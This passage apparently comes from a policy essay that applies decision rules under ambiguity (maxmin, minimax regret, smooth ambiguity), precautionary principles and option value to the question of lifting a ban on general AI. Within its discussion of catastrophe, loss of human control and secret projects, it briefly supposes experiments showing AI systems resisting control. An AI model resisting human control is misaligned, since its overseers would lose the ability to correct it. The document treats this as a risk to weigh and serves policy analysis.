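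Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, derive the same result for a doctor who must choose between watching a patient and treating aggressively. The doctor knows only that the chance of illness lies within some interval. If aggressive treatment makes the illness harmless but has side effects, its outcome is the same whether or not the patient is ill, just as the ban's outcome is the same in every state. The doctor should treat if the midpoint of the interval is above the break-even chance of illness, and watch if it is below. Dominitz and Manski credit the analysis to a 2018 work by Manski.

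Using the midpoint gives the same answer as treating all probabilities between 1% and 15% as equally likely, because their average is 8%. But the government reaches the midpoint by comparing the two largest mistakes it could make, without claiming that 3% is as likely as 12%. The midpoint result depends on there being only two options and on expected value changing in a straight line with p. Adding a third option could change the largest regrets in the ways described earlier.

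### Ranking options only when every probability agrees

All of these rules give the government an answer for the whole range of probabilities, but Bewley's approach, which economists call the unanimity rule, may not. Under it, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value at every probability in the range. A related approach, often called maximality, permits any option unless another has a higher expected value at every probability.

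On a range of 1% to 15%, lifting is better at the bottom and keeping is better at the top, so the rule doesn't rank them and both are permissible. The table shows what happens on this range and three others:

| Range | Maxmin expected utility | Minimax regret | Unanimity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 8% | Lift | Lift | Lifting is better |
| 1% to 15% | Keep | Lift | No ranking |
| 1% to 20% | Keep | Keep | No ranking |
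| 10% to 20% | Keep | Keep | Keeping is better |

A government still has to do something when it has no ranking. Bewley adds an inertia assumption, that people stay with the status quo unless an alternative is better at every probability in the range. With the range of 1% to 15%, a government would keep an existing ban, but it would also leave general AI legal if there were no ban. Two countries with the same evidence and values could therefore follow opposite policies indefinitely because only one had passed a ban before the experts reported. A government using maxmin expected utility with this range would choose a ban whether or not one was already in force.

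Bewley calls inertia an additional assumption that is consistent with rationality but not required by it, and he defends it partly because it protects people from exploitation. Somebody who can't rank several options might pay a small fee to swap A for B, another to swap B for C, and a third to swap C for A. She would end up where she started, with less money. A government that couldn't rank its options could likewise spend money on lifting the ban, restoring it and lifting it again. If it followed the inertia assumption, it would leave the ban in place.

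Bewley's case for inertia fits the ban imperfectly. In one version, inertia applies to options that come as a surprise, but a government that bans a technology can foresee proposals to lift the ban. In another version, people foresee the new options, but Bewley needs an independence assumption to prove that a sensible plan with inertia exists. Roughly, the outcome of the new choice must be unrelated to the rest of the person's affairs. This assumption fits the ban poorly, because allowing general AI would affect almost everything else a government does.

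The unanimity rule and maxmin expected utility allow the government to lift the ban at the same point. Lifting is better at every probability in the range if it is better at the highest, U, so 100 − 1,100U must be above zero and U must be below 9.1%. The rules differ in how the government would justify keeping the ban if the range were 1% to 15%. Under maxmin expected utility, it would claim that keeping the ban was better, while under the unanimity rule it could say only that nobody had shown lifting to be better.

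Gilboa and colleagues connect the two rules by separating two kinds of rational choice. A choice is objectively rational if the person making it can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others can't convince her that it is wrong. They model the objective kind with the unanimity rule. For cases that rule leaves undecided, they add a condition called Caution, which requires the chooser to take an option with a certain result over an uncertain one, unless the uncertain one is at least as good under every probability in the set. Together with some standard conditions, this leads to maxmin expected utility on the same set.

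Maxmin expected utility therefore favours the certain option, while the unanimity rule with inertia favours the status quo. In the running table the ban is both, so the two rules lift it at the same upper bound. They can differ when the status quo is the uncertain option, so a rule that keeps a ban in place is not necessarily cautious in other respects. Suppose that the ban is in force but secret projects will cause a loss of 100 if general AI is dangerous, and that an inspection programme costing 5 would prevent that loss. The expected gain from the programme is 100p − 5, which runs from −4 at a probability of 1% to 10 at 15%. Because the gain can be negative or positive, the unanimity rule does not rank the options, and a government with inertia does without inspections. Under maxmin expected utility, the worst-case expected value is −15 without the programme and −5 with it, so the government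 sets it up.

### Weighting the probabilities themselves

The rules so far treat every probability in the range alike. An expert might object that 15% is possible but far-fetched, and that most of the evidence points to 2% or 3%. The smooth ambiguity model, which Klibanoff and colleagues published in 2005, can use this information.

It needs two inputs besides the range, as *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) explains. The government has to put a weight on each probability, to express how credible it is. It also has to choose a function, φ, that describes how much it dislikes a wide spread of expected values. The score of an option is:

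Sum over p of [ weight of p × φ(expected value of the option at p) ]

If φ is a straight line, the rule reduces to expected value at the average probability, so the spread of probabilities makes no difference. If φ bends downwards, an expected value below the average lowers the score by more than one equally far above the average raises it.

Suppose, for simplicity, that only 1% and 15% are possible and that they are equally credible. The average of 89 and −65 is 12, so a government maximising expected value lifts the ban. Now let φ double expected losses. This φ has a kink at zero where the published model would have a smooth curve, but it works in the same way. Lifting the ban now scores −20.5, the average of 89 and −130, so the government keeps it. The government would also keep the ban under any φ of this kind that weighted losses more than about 1.4 times as heavily as gains. But if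 1% were three times as credible as 15%, lifting the ban would score about 34 even with losses doubled, so the government would lift it.

Under this model, the decision doesn't depend only on the ends of the range. The model can also represent very different attitudes to uncertainty, since a government that penalised expected losses heavily enough would make the same choice as one using maxmin expected utility. The drawback is that experts who gave a range because they couldn't agree on a probability must now agree on how likely each probability in the range is. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* gives this as a reason for preferring the weighted average of best and worst, which uses the range without assigning probabilities within it.

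If the experts could agree on the weights, a Bayesian would average the probabilities, get 8%, and lift the ban. A government that accepted the same weights but kept the ban would have to explain why not knowing p was itself a reason to keep it, in addition to the risk of catastrophe.

### Is it reasonable to avoid unknown odds?

The usual defence of that dislike starts from an experiment Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second urn also holds 100 balls, each red or black, but the player doesn't know how many there are of each colour. She names a colour, draws a ball from one of the urns, and wins a prize if the ball is that colour. Many people would rather draw from the first urn, whichever colour they have to name.

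No single probability can explain this pattern. Someone who prefers the first urn when betting on red must think the chance of red in the second urn is below 50%. If she also prefers the first urn when betting on black, she must think the same about black, so the two chances would add up to less than 100%. A range can explain the pattern. If the chance of red in the second urn could be anything from 30% to 70%, the lowest chance of winning there is 30% for either colour, compared with 50% in the first urn. Economists call this preference for known odds ambiguity aversion.

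The same attitude can determine whether a ban is lifted. Suppose two technologies have the payoffs in the running table, but one has a well-established 8% chance of catastrophe and the other a chance between 1% and 15%. Under maxmin expected utility, the first scores 12 and the second −65. A government using this rule would allow the first and ban the second, although the midpoint of the second technology's range is also 8%.

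Bayesians have several objections to treating this as wisdom. People may have learned to avoid unknown odds when someone else, such as a used-car dealer or the person who filled the urn, knows them. That habit is sensible in a market, but it is no reason to avoid a gamble whose odds nobody knows. A player can also remove the ambiguity by tossing a coin to decide which colour to name. She then has a 50% chance of winning from the second urn however many red balls it holds, so she has little reason to pay extra for the first.

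The coin-toss reply works for the urn, because a bet on red and a bet on black offset each other, but it doesn't work for the ban. If general AI is dangerous, no available policy produces a gain that would offset the loss from lifting the ban. Tossing a coin to decide whether to lift the ban would only halve the expected gain or loss from lifting it.

Another objection is that the least favourable probability changes with the bet. The player treats red as a 30% chance when she bets on red and as a 70% chance when she bets on black. A Bayesian would say that she should settle on one probability. Defenders of ranges answer that she isn't being inconsistent, because neither 30% nor 70% is her estimate. Bewley goes further and sees no good normative argument that people must be able to compare every pair of options when they don't know the probabilities.

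Bewley also argues that Bayesian theory describes everyday life poorly. If two people with the same aims and information choose differently, a Bayesian usually has to conclude that they hold different probabilities and so should be willing to bet against each other. But people often disagree about joint decisions and seldom bet on them. If people hold ranges of probabilities instead, both will want to bet only if one person's lower bound is above the other's upper bound. The lack of betting could have other causes, such as fear that the other side knows something, but Bewley finds that explanation hard to reconcile with how attached people are to their own decisions.

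Laboratory evidence is less one-sided than Ellsberg's example suggests. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) tested whether people's choices satisfied the full set of conditions behind expected value, with known and unknown odds. Overall, the choices were as consistent with the theory when the odds were unknown as when they were known. However, other theories had more room to improve on it when the odds were unknown, and people differed considerably.

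We may also learn little about a ban from experiments with small prizes. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) shows that, in both the maxmin and the smooth models, choices depart substantially from expected value only when the stakes are large. In the running case, lifting the ban is worth 12 at the midpoint of the range but has a maxmin score of −65, a difference of 77. If every payoff were a thousandth as large, the difference would be 0.077, and few people would notice which rule they were using. The choice of rule could matter enormously for general AI, but no experimenter can offer stakes of that size.

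Evidence about what people do can't establish what a government ought to do. A citizen who dislikes unknown odds might still want her government to average the experts' estimates if always assuming the worst probability in the range meant giving up technologies that would probably help her.

### Who decides how wide the range is?

The illustrative range came from a panel that agreed on its bounds. Actual experts have not agreed on bounds, and the obvious way to build a range from their disagreement is to include every estimate. Some AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at or near zero and others think it is close to certain, so the range would run from almost 0% to almost 100%.

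A range of probabilities helps only if it excludes some of them. Stewart (2024) points out in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* that maxmin expected utility and maximin coincide when the range excludes nothing. If the worst outcome has a probability of 100%, lifting the ban has an expected value of −1,000, the same as the value of that outcome, so the ban again becomes permanent. Minimax regret also keeps the ban, since the midpoint of the range is about 50%, and the weighted average lifts it only if the worst case gets less than about 9% of the weight.

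Leaving out the most extreme answers would not help much, since the middle 90% in the 2023 AI Impacts survey still ranged from 0% to 70%. Just over half of the researchers in the next round gave at least 10%, and a government would have to set aside all their views to bring the upper bound below 9.1%. Minimax regret allows a higher upper bound, up to about 18% when the lower bound is near zero, but the government would still have to disregard the roughly a quarter of respondents who gave at least 25%.

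A range made from a survey can mix each expert's uncertainty about her own figure with disagreement among the experts. A range of 1% to 15% could mean that every expert thinks the evidence is compatible with any figure in that range, or that half are sure of 1% and half are sure of 15%. If the range reflects disagreement, a few experts at its ends can have a great deal of power over the decision. When nine experts say 1% and one says 15%, the average is 2.4%, but under maxmin expected utility the government keeps the ban because of that one expert. When nine say 14% and one says 1%, the average is 12.7%, but the midpoint of the range is 7.5%, so under minimax regret the government lifts the ban.

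One response is to separate the probabilities that the evidence can't rule out from those that should guide the decision. Gilboa and colleagues note that many people find maxmin expected utility unreasonable when the set represents only hard evidence. If a government drops their Caution condition, it can use the full set to work out what it could prove to others and a smaller set within it to decide. For example, it might accept that nobody can disprove a probability of 15% but base its decision on 2% to 8%, in which case it would lift the ban. If it shrank the smaller set to a single number, it would be using ordinary expected value. The theory allows any smaller set and doesn't identify the right one.

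Dominitz and Manski suggest avoiding a sharp edge to the range by giving each possible value a degree of membership between 0 and 1, which expresses how seriously the decision maker takes it. Unlike probabilities, the degrees need not add up to one. In their version of minimax regret, the government multiplies the regret at each value by that value's degree of membership before looking for the largest result.

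Suppose that every value between 1% and 15% has full membership, but a few experts insist on 50%. At 50%, lifting the ban has a regret of 450. If the government gave that figure full membership, it would keep the ban, because the regret from keeping it is only 89. With a membership of 0.1, the weighted regret falls to 45, and the government lifts the ban as before. The decision changes at a membership of about 0.2. This approach is more flexible than fully including or excluding the dissenters, but somebody still has to decide whether to give their figure 0.1 or 0.3. Dominitz and Manski call this task subjective and plan to find out whether real decision makers consider the idea useful.

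Dominitz and Manski also give an example of a range set by habit. Medical statisticians calculating confidence intervals for the chance of an illness usually allow any value from 0 to 1. Dominitz and Manski know of no ready explanation for this practice, and they suspect that few clinicians think every value equally possible. A government that adopted the widest range for AI because it seemed neutral would also be making a choice. Under any of these rules, that choice favours the ban unless the government gives almost no weight to the worst case.

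Trimming the range means judging whose estimates are credible, and there are several defensible ways to do that. The government could count only people with a good forecasting record, which would tend to lower the range, since superforecasters have given much lower estimates of extinction risk than specialists have. It could count only specialists in AI safety, which would probably raise it. Or it could ignore credentials and exclude any figure whose author can't defend it with a written argument that others can check. The last approach is the most open to scrutiny, but someone has to judge whether an argument for 40% is good enough, and the people best able to do so may be the same experts who already disagree.

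Experts can still find it easier to agree on a bound than on a number. Under maxmin expected utility, two experts who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and 5% don't have to settle their disagreement, because both accept that the chance is below the 9.1% threshold. But they do have to agree on the values that determine the threshold. If a catastrophe counts as −10,000, the threshold is about 1%, which is above one expert's estimate and below the other's.

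Experts who know the rule may also adjust their estimates to get the result they want. Under maxmin expected utility, one panel member could preserve the ban by raising her estimate from 8% to 10%, and nobody could offset this with a lower estimate. Under minimax regret, optimists can pull the midpoint down, but only a little, since an estimate of 1% can fall by at most one point while an estimate of 15% can rise by 85. A government could reduce the temptation by deciding whose estimates count, and how it will trim them, before it asks for any. But many of the likely panel members have already published their estimates, so whoever writes the trimming rule will often know what result it will produce.

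## Do precautionary principles guide the decision or block every option?

Since the 1980s, governments have written precautionary principles into many treaties on health and the environment. Such a principle can apply before experts agree on a probability or a range. Supporters often cite asbestos. Regulators waited for proof that it caused lung disease, and the proof often came too late to prevent the damage. But the name covers several principles, which give different answers about a ban on general AI.

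### Three versions of the principle

The weakest version of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. If there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not delay cost-effective measures merely because scientists are not yet certain.

The Rio version of the precautionary principle removes lack of proof as an argument against starting a ban on general AI, but it doesn't give an argument for one. A government could comply by passing a modest safety law instead. Once a ban is in force, the spirit of the Rio version rules out lifting it just because nobody has proved that general AI is dangerous. A government could still lift it because a system had passed a test or because the ban cost too much. The Rio version therefore doesn't make a ban permanent, but it doesn't set a threshold for lifting one.

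Sunstein considers the Rio version trivial because, he says, everyone already complies with it. The history of asbestos and the debate about AI suggest otherwise. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites the lawyer John McGinnis, who wants to postpone any regulation of AI's existential threat until regulators know more. The Rio version rules out that argument. The philosopher Daniel Steel adds that it limits which decision rules a government may use. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis needs numerical probabilities, so a government that has none should use a rule that works without them.

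A stronger version creates a duty to act. In the economist Alan Randall's general form, when a threat is worse than some level T and the evidence for it is better than some level E, the response should be stronger than some level R. Human extinction would exceed any reasonable T, so the dispute over starting a ban would be about E. The ban could end when the evidence of danger fell below E if the duty lapses at that point, but the formula doesn't specify whether it does. Gardiner's principle has the same form, and when a ban could end under it depends on the plausibility filter.

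Randall also wants remedies to produce both evidence and protection. He would accept weaker evidence of danger as grounds for a remedy that is likely to teach people more about the threat. By that standard, testing a contained prototype is easier to justify than a ban under which nobody learns anything.

The third version puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists from North America and Europe adopted it at the Wingspread conference in 1998. A ban on general AI would be the default and would need no proof of danger. The ban would end when a developer showed that its system was safe, so this version does have a threshold for lifting it, although someone has to decide how much proof is enough.

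A precautionary rule can require less than certainty that general AI is safe. This addresses critics' objection that nobody can prove absolute safety and that all progress would stop. With the values in the running table, a government that maximised expected value would lift the ban once it was 90.9% confident that general AI was safe. The same reasoning would support a 99.9% standard if a catastrophe were 999 times as bad as safe general AI is good. If the law said only "proven safe", the decision would depend on who was judging.

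The burden of proof also affects what people find out. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a company that must show its product is safe has a reason to study the dangers, but it may prefer not to know about them if the product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise. A company that must show safety would also have a reason to choose tests it expected to pass, so a regulator would have to design the tests or at least check them.

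### Does a small risk of ruin become a certainty?

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue for forbidding any action that might ruin society as a whole until its supporters can show with near-certainty that it is safe. They call a loss "ruin" if recovery is impossible, as when a gambler loses his whole fortune and can't return to the game. For harms that stay local, they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They would severely limit genetically modified organisms, which they think could do harm worldwide, but they consider the damage from nuclear accidents comparatively limited.

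Their main argument is about repetition. If each exposure has an independent chance p of causing ruin, the chance of ruin after n exposures is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each gamble carries a one in 10,000 chance of total ruin, the cumulative chance of ruin reaches 99.3% after 50,000 gambles. Someone who finds the first gamble reasonable will probably find the next one reasonable too. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

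A small risk of ruin stays small if people take it only once. This would be the case if a government let one company release one system and kept the ban for everyone else. If the government lifted the ban altogether, developers would keep releasing new systems, and the risk would accumulate. With ten releases a year for 50 years, a risk of one in 10,000 per release adds up to about 5%, and a risk of one in 1,000 adds up to about 39%.

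An endless series of releases does not make a catastrophe certain if the risk per release falls fast enough. If the first release has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and each later release has half the risk of the one before, the total risk stays below 2% however many releases there are. But the risk per release could also rise, because developers would be building increasingly capable systems.

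Keeping the ban might also be a repeated gamble. Every year, a secret project could build a dangerous system, or an engineered virus could appear that only general AI would have stopped. Taleb and colleagues treat the risk from nature's ordinary variations as practically zero, because life has survived them for billions of years. That record is little evidence about the risk from secret laboratories or engineered viruses. If the yearly risk were as high with the ban as without it, the repetition argument would be no reason to keep the ban.

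Another of their arguments would apply even to a single release. They measure harm by how much is destroyed and for how long, so destruction that lasts forever counts as infinitely bad. Any chance of it, however small, then outweighs every finite gain.

If extinction counts as infinitely bad, every option that risks it is equally bad. Lifting the ban now with a 50% chance of extinction would score the same as releasing a tested system with a one-in-a-billion chance. The benefits of general AI might also last as long as humanity does, in which case it is unclear why they should count as finite. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, an essay for the Institute for Law & AI, Phillips-Robins (2022) calls it implausible to treat extinction as infinitely bad, since people accept some risk of death in exchange for other things they value.

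Taleb and colleagues argue that controlled experiments can't reveal every effect of an action on some complex systems, so assurances that the action will do no harm are unreliable. If that is true of general AI, no test could provide the near-certainty of safety that Taleb and colleagues require, and the ban would be permanent in practice.

### One release or the whole series?

The repetition argument only works if someone adds up the risks. A principle with a threshold usually doesn't specify which choices to add together. In *Time for caution*, the philosopher Thoma (2022) sees this as a serious weakness. Risks large enough to trigger a precautionary principle typically build up over time, so the principle has to restrict a whole sequence of choices. People can then put off complying, because the threshold is so vague that one more step never seems to cross it, and because they tend to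 ignore risks they have already survived.

The philosopher Vredenburgh applies the precautionary principle to AI in a reply to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. Each new system is only slightly more advanced than the last and adds very little to the chance of extinction, while its benefits, in medicine or public services for example, may be considerable. The releases trigger the principle when assessed together, but not when assessed one at a time. She doubts that politicians will assess them together, given how short-sighted they have been about climate change.

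Suppose the precautionary principle applies to any activity with at least a 1% chance of catastrophe, and each release has an independent 0.1% chance. The principle wouldn't apply to any single release, but the cumulative chance of catastrophe would pass 1% with the eleventh release and reach about 9.5% after a hundred.

Vredenburgh thinks the principle, applied to a single release, would probably require going ahead. That seems too strong, because a release below the threshold falls outside the principle, and another rule, such as expected value, would have to justify it.

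Some risks don't come from any single release. Vredenburgh uses Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, such as nuclear war, which arrive abruptly, and accumulative risks, which gradually weaken society until a shock brings it down. Before the financial crisis, for example, banks ran down their cash reserves for decades, and the system coped with shocks until reserves fell too low. Central banks now run stress tests on the system, and Vredenburgh wants similar checks on how well society could withstand shocks involving AI. The ban allows narrow AI tools, but their widespread use could create the same kind of weakness.

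One repair is to apply the threshold to everything that lifting the ban would permit. This suits a complete repeal, because that decision covers the whole series of releases. But it could also block the first few releases, even if they were much safer than later ones.

A government could instead issue licences and limit the total risk to, say, 1%, with each licence using up part of that limit. After ten safe releases, however, the next applicant could argue that the earlier risks were over and that only a 0.1% risk lay ahead. This would be only partly true, because the older systems would still be running and one of them might have an undiscovered fault. The government would have to estimate how much of the old risk remained.

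Limiting the calculation to a fixed period is simpler but arbitrary. With ten releases a year, each carrying a one in 10,000 risk, the total is about 0.1% over one year, 1% over ten years and 9.5% over a century.

A better guide is to count every release that the decision would make hard to prevent. A government that could restore the ban after each release could reasonably judge releases in small batches, but if the first would start a race that nobody could stop, the government should judge the whole series before allowing it. The same reasoning applies to keeping the ban. Renewing it for one more year may do little harm, but a government that always renews it has chosen a permanent ban and should weigh the harm a permanent ban would do.

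### Is keeping the ban forbidden too?

Sunstein's best-known objection is that a strong precautionary principle forbids everything. The principle he describes requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. Every policy carries such a risk. Lifting the ban might lead to extinction, but keeping it might leave people without a cure or vaccine they need. Phillips-Robins agrees that a regulator can't use the principle to determine whether building AI or refraining is riskier.

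In 2003 the philosopher Martin Peterson formulated a version of the precautionary principle that rules out any option with some chance of an outcome worse than a fixed level. In the running case, a level of −500 rules out both lifting the ban now and testing first, which leaves only keeping the ban. But if the list of states includes one in which keeping the ban ends in catastrophe, the principle rules out that option too, and the government has none left.

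Randall replies that Sunstein's argument assumes that any risk, however small, triggers the precautionary principle and that acting and not acting are about equally risky. Most versions of the principle apply only to severe harms, and historical case studies suggest that the risks on the two sides are usually unequal. A principle for the ban could cover only extinction and permanent loss of human control. The ordinary harms of keeping the ban, including deaths from diseases that general AI might have cured, would then not trigger it. The principle would no longer block both keeping and lifting the ban, but only because it was decided in advance that those deaths matter less.

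Steel uses proportionality to keep the precautionary principle from blocking every option. Proportionality has two parts, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version of the principle may not recommend both for and against the same precaution. Efficiency means choosing the cheapest of the precautions that pass this test. To apply the principle, a government first chooses a safety target, then looks for the weakest requirement for evidence that still gives consistent advice.

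Suppose the government wants to avoid human extinction and first requires only that someone can describe how it might happen. General AI meets this requirement, so the principle recommends a ban. But people can also describe how the ban would drive a project underground, so the same version recommends against the ban. The government therefore has to require stronger evidence, such as experimental results or signs that a secret project exists. If experiments showed AI systems resisting control and inspectors found no secret projects, the principle would support the ban. If there were good evidence of both dangers, the government would need a different precaution, perhaps a ban with stricter inspections.

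Under Steel's approach, the ban could end in two ways. New evidence might show that general AI no longer met the requirement, or a less burdensome precaution, such as a reliable test, might meet the same safety target. Whether a test would be enough depends on the target. A test might keep the chance of extinction below 0.1%, but no realistic test could reduce it to zero.

Other defenders argue that a government's duty not to harm its population is stronger than its duty to provide benefits, so deaths from an AI system it had allowed would count for more than deaths from a disease that AI might have cured. This argument works better for a new drug than for a ban, because a government that keeps a ban is also acting when it stops people from building something that might have saved lives.

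Simon Caney points out that the rich would receive most of the benefits of gambling with the climate, while the poor would bear much of the harm. His argument doesn't depend on the difference between acting and refraining. General AI is similar in that everyone would face the risk of extinction, while developers might take much of the profit. But if it produced cheap cures, the benefits could reach almost everyone. Caney's objection would then be weaker, although people could still complain that nobody had asked them.

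Randall accepts that a precaution shouldn't raise the overall level of threat, so someone has to compare the risks of the ban with those of lifting it. Similarly, Phillips-Robins argues that regulators can sensibly set the threshold for applying the precautionary principle only by using probabilities, and that they might then as well do a cost-benefit analysis. But comparing two risks takes less information than measuring them. Experts might agree that open development was more likely than a secret project to end in catastrophe, even if they couldn't agree on the probability of either.

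### Peterson's proof that the principle is incoherent

In 2006 Peterson argued that no serious version of the precautionary principle can serve as a decision rule, because each conflicts with reasonable conditions on rational choice. The only information about probability his proofs require is which of two outcomes is more likely.

One proof concerns a simple version of the principle, under which an option is better if it is less likely to end in a fatal outcome, and two options are equally good if they are equally likely to do so. Suppose two policies each have a 10% chance of catastrophe. The first has a 9% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of permanent loss of control, and the second has the reverse. The principle ranks the policies equally, but someone who thinks extinction is the worse outcome should prefer the second. Peterson's condition requires this preference, because under it,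 making a worse outcome less likely is an improvement if all else is equal. Defenders can avoid the contradiction by letting other considerations break ties.

His other proof is harder to reject because it uses a weaker principle. This principle applies only if the two options' fatal outcomes are equally bad, neither outcome is negligibly unlikely, and one is sufficiently more likely than the other. Suppose a slow testing programme has a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe and a quick one has a 2% chance, but the quick one is more likely to bring large benefits. If that difference in risk is large enough for the principle to apply, it rules out the quick programme, whatever the benefits. The principle is therefore incompatible with Peterson's other condition, that a better chance of good outcomes can sometimes make up for a somewhat higher risk of a fatal one.

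Randall thinks Peterson tests the principle in the wrong setting. Peterson assumes a complete list of outcomes, a full ranking of them and at least rough likelihoods, while precautionary principles are meant for situations where people lack these. Boyer-Kassem, in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, conjectures that the principle can be a coherent decision rule. He argues that anyone who accepts the principle in Peterson's form already denies that ordinary benefits can compensate for fatal outcomes, so Peterson can't simply assume that they can. Steel objects that any precise figure for how much extra benefit would offset a given increase in the risk of catastrophe would be arbitrary.

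Stewart answers these objections with more general proofs. They allow for some outcomes that nobody can compare in value or likelihood, and they don't require benefits to offset risks precisely. The second contradiction follows as long as, in one suitable pair of options, the one with the clearly higher risk of catastrophe is still acceptable.

A defender can still deny that any such pair exists. For the ban, that means refusing anything that noticeably raises the chance of catastrophe, whatever the benefits. People who think that no gain can outweigh extinction may accept this. Everyone else has to give up the principle as a strict decision rule. They could keep the Rio version or the burden of proof, which guide how a government argues and gathers evidence without ranking the options.

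Stewart also suggests considering trade-offs first and then applying caution. The decision-maker would keep only the options that have the highest expected value under at least one probability in the range, then choose among them by maxmin expected utility.

Suppose the chance of danger is between 1% and 15% and a test with a 5% miss rate is available. Lifting the ban now is best at 1% and testing is best at 15%. Keeping the ban is never best within the range, so the government discards that option. It then chooses testing, because the lowest expected value of testing is about 60, compared with −65 for lifting now. Paul Bartha and his co-authors propose the reverse order, which is to avoid catastrophe first and only then maximise expected value. Under that order, the government would keep the ban, because it is the only option in the running table with no chance of catastrophe, and would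 never run the test.

### What the law requires

Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a duty under international law to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. In their view, precaution has spread from environmental law to public health and dangerous technologies, and is now a general principle of international law. They argue that the warnings of many leading AI experts meet the usual threshold of serious or irreversible damage, so states can't use scientific disagreement as an excuse for inaction. They also base the duty on the right to life, which international courts and monitoring bodies already have the power to enforce.

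Some rulings support precautionary principles. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that states must guard against damage by seabed contractors they sponsor if there are plausible signs of risk, even when the scientific evidence is insufficient. The European Court of Human Rights cited the precautionary principle when it found that Romania had violated people's rights by failing to seriously assess certain industrial risks and inform the public.

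The three lawyers acknowledge that other rulings point the other way. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of international law. In 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to hold that a precautionary approach to a river treaty reversed the burden of proof. None of these cases was about AI.

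Even if states have a duty to regulate, they may not need a ban to fulfil it. A state could argue that it was acting with due care if it imposed safety rules and shared information with other governments. Druzin and colleagues go further at one point, arguing that governments should not authorise AI products until people fully understand the possible harms, including any threat to human existence. If full understanding were a condition for ending a ban, most tests could not show that it had been met.

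On a weaker reading, precaution permits restrictions but doesn't require them. This could help a country defend a ban against a trade complaint. In a case about asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A WTO agreement on food safety and animal and plant health also lets countries adopt provisional measures when scientific evidence is insufficient. A ban on general AI could follow that model, with a duty to review the ban as evidence arrives.

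American lawyers disagree about whether regulators need a special rule for such dangers. Farber discusses using a weighted average of the best and worst cases when agencies can't estimate a catastrophe's probability. Phillips-Robins sides with Friedman and argues that regulators always have probabilities to work with. He wants agencies to start from cost-benefit analysis and rejects the precautionary principle as unjustified in theory and indeterminate in practice. He also thinks cost-benefit analysis is too well established in American regulation to replace.

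He illustrates the indeterminacy with a pandemic. No policy can rule out the worst case, so the principle supports doing something but doesn't determine what to do or how much to spend. The objection is weaker for the ban, where the government has three definite options. One of them rules out a catastrophe caused by general AI, if the ban holds.

Phillips-Robins admits that cost-benefit analysis also has trouble with extinction. The judge Richard Posner estimates that human extinction would cost at least $600 trillion. At that minimum, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would count as a $600 million loss, and regulators might ban harmless research because somebody had imagined a way for it to destroy the world. Phillips-Robins therefore wants agencies to support such calculations with a plausible argument in words. The decision on the ban would probably have to depend mainly on that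 argument, since published estimates fall on both sides of the break-even probability.

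## When does waiting for more evidence stop being worthwhile?

A government can lift the ban later, once it knows more about the danger, but it can't undo a catastrophe. Keeping the ban therefore has option value, the gain from leaving a choice open while information arrives.

Economists first worked this out for wild land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that a planner who may later learn how much a wilderness is worth should be more reluctant to build on it now, even if she is not averse to risk. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. The OECD lists three conditions for this kind of option value: uncertainty, an irreversible decision and a chance to learn more.

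Suppose general AI has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and the government can lift the ban this year or next year. With the values in the running table, lifting it now has an expected value of 45. Waiting a year reduces the value of safe general AI from 100 to 90. If a study during that year will reveal whether general AI is dangerous, the government can lift the ban if it is safe and keep the ban if it isn't, so waiting has an expected value of 95% of 90, or 85.5. If no information arrives and the government lifts the ban anyway, it takes the same risk a year later, and the expected value is 35.5.

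The option value is 50, the difference between 85.5 and 35.5. The study is worth less, 40.5, because a government that expected no study would have lifted the ban at once, which is worth 45. *Information and the concept of option value* makes the same distinction between option value and the value of information in the whole decision.

A study that can't change the decision is not worth waiting for. If it could only show that the chance of danger was 3% or 7%, the government would lift the ban in either case and would have lost a year's benefits by waiting. But a study doesn't have to be very good to be worth the wait. If it never raises a false alarm, it is worth waiting a year for as long as it would detect a real danger at least 19% of the time.

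### How many years?

Now suppose that research continues every year, and that each year it has a 30% chance of uncovering the danger if there is one. The government keeps the ban permanently if researchers find a danger, and otherwise lifts it after a fixed number of years. Each year of waiting costs another 10 if general AI is safe. The expected values are:

| Years of waiting | If the chance of danger is 1% | If it is 5% | If it is 20% |
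|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 | 45 | −120 |
| 1 | 82.1 | 50.5 | −68 |
| 2 | 74.3 | 51.5 | −34 |
| 3 | 65.9 | 49.4 | −12.6 |
| 6 | 38.4 | 32.1 | 8.5 |
| 8 | 19.2 | 16.1 | 4.5 |

Somebody who starts from 1% should lift the ban immediately, somebody who starts from 5% should wait two years, and somebody who starts from 20% should wait six. The last two agree that the ban should stay in place for the next two years.

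Another year of waiting is worthwhile if the harm that research would prevent is larger than the benefit people would lose. If p is the chance of danger that remains, this means:

p × 30% × 1,000 > (1 − p) × 10

This holds when p is above about 3.2%. The government should therefore stop waiting well below 9.1%, the probability at which lifting the ban now and never lifting it are equally good. Bostrom's timing model uses similar quantities, with deaths as the harm from delay.

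The answer depends heavily on the invented 30% annual chance that research without a prototype would uncover the danger. If that chance were only 10%, someone who started from 5% should not wait at all. A government that used maximin would not need this number, but it would wait for ever.

### Waiting can be irreversible too

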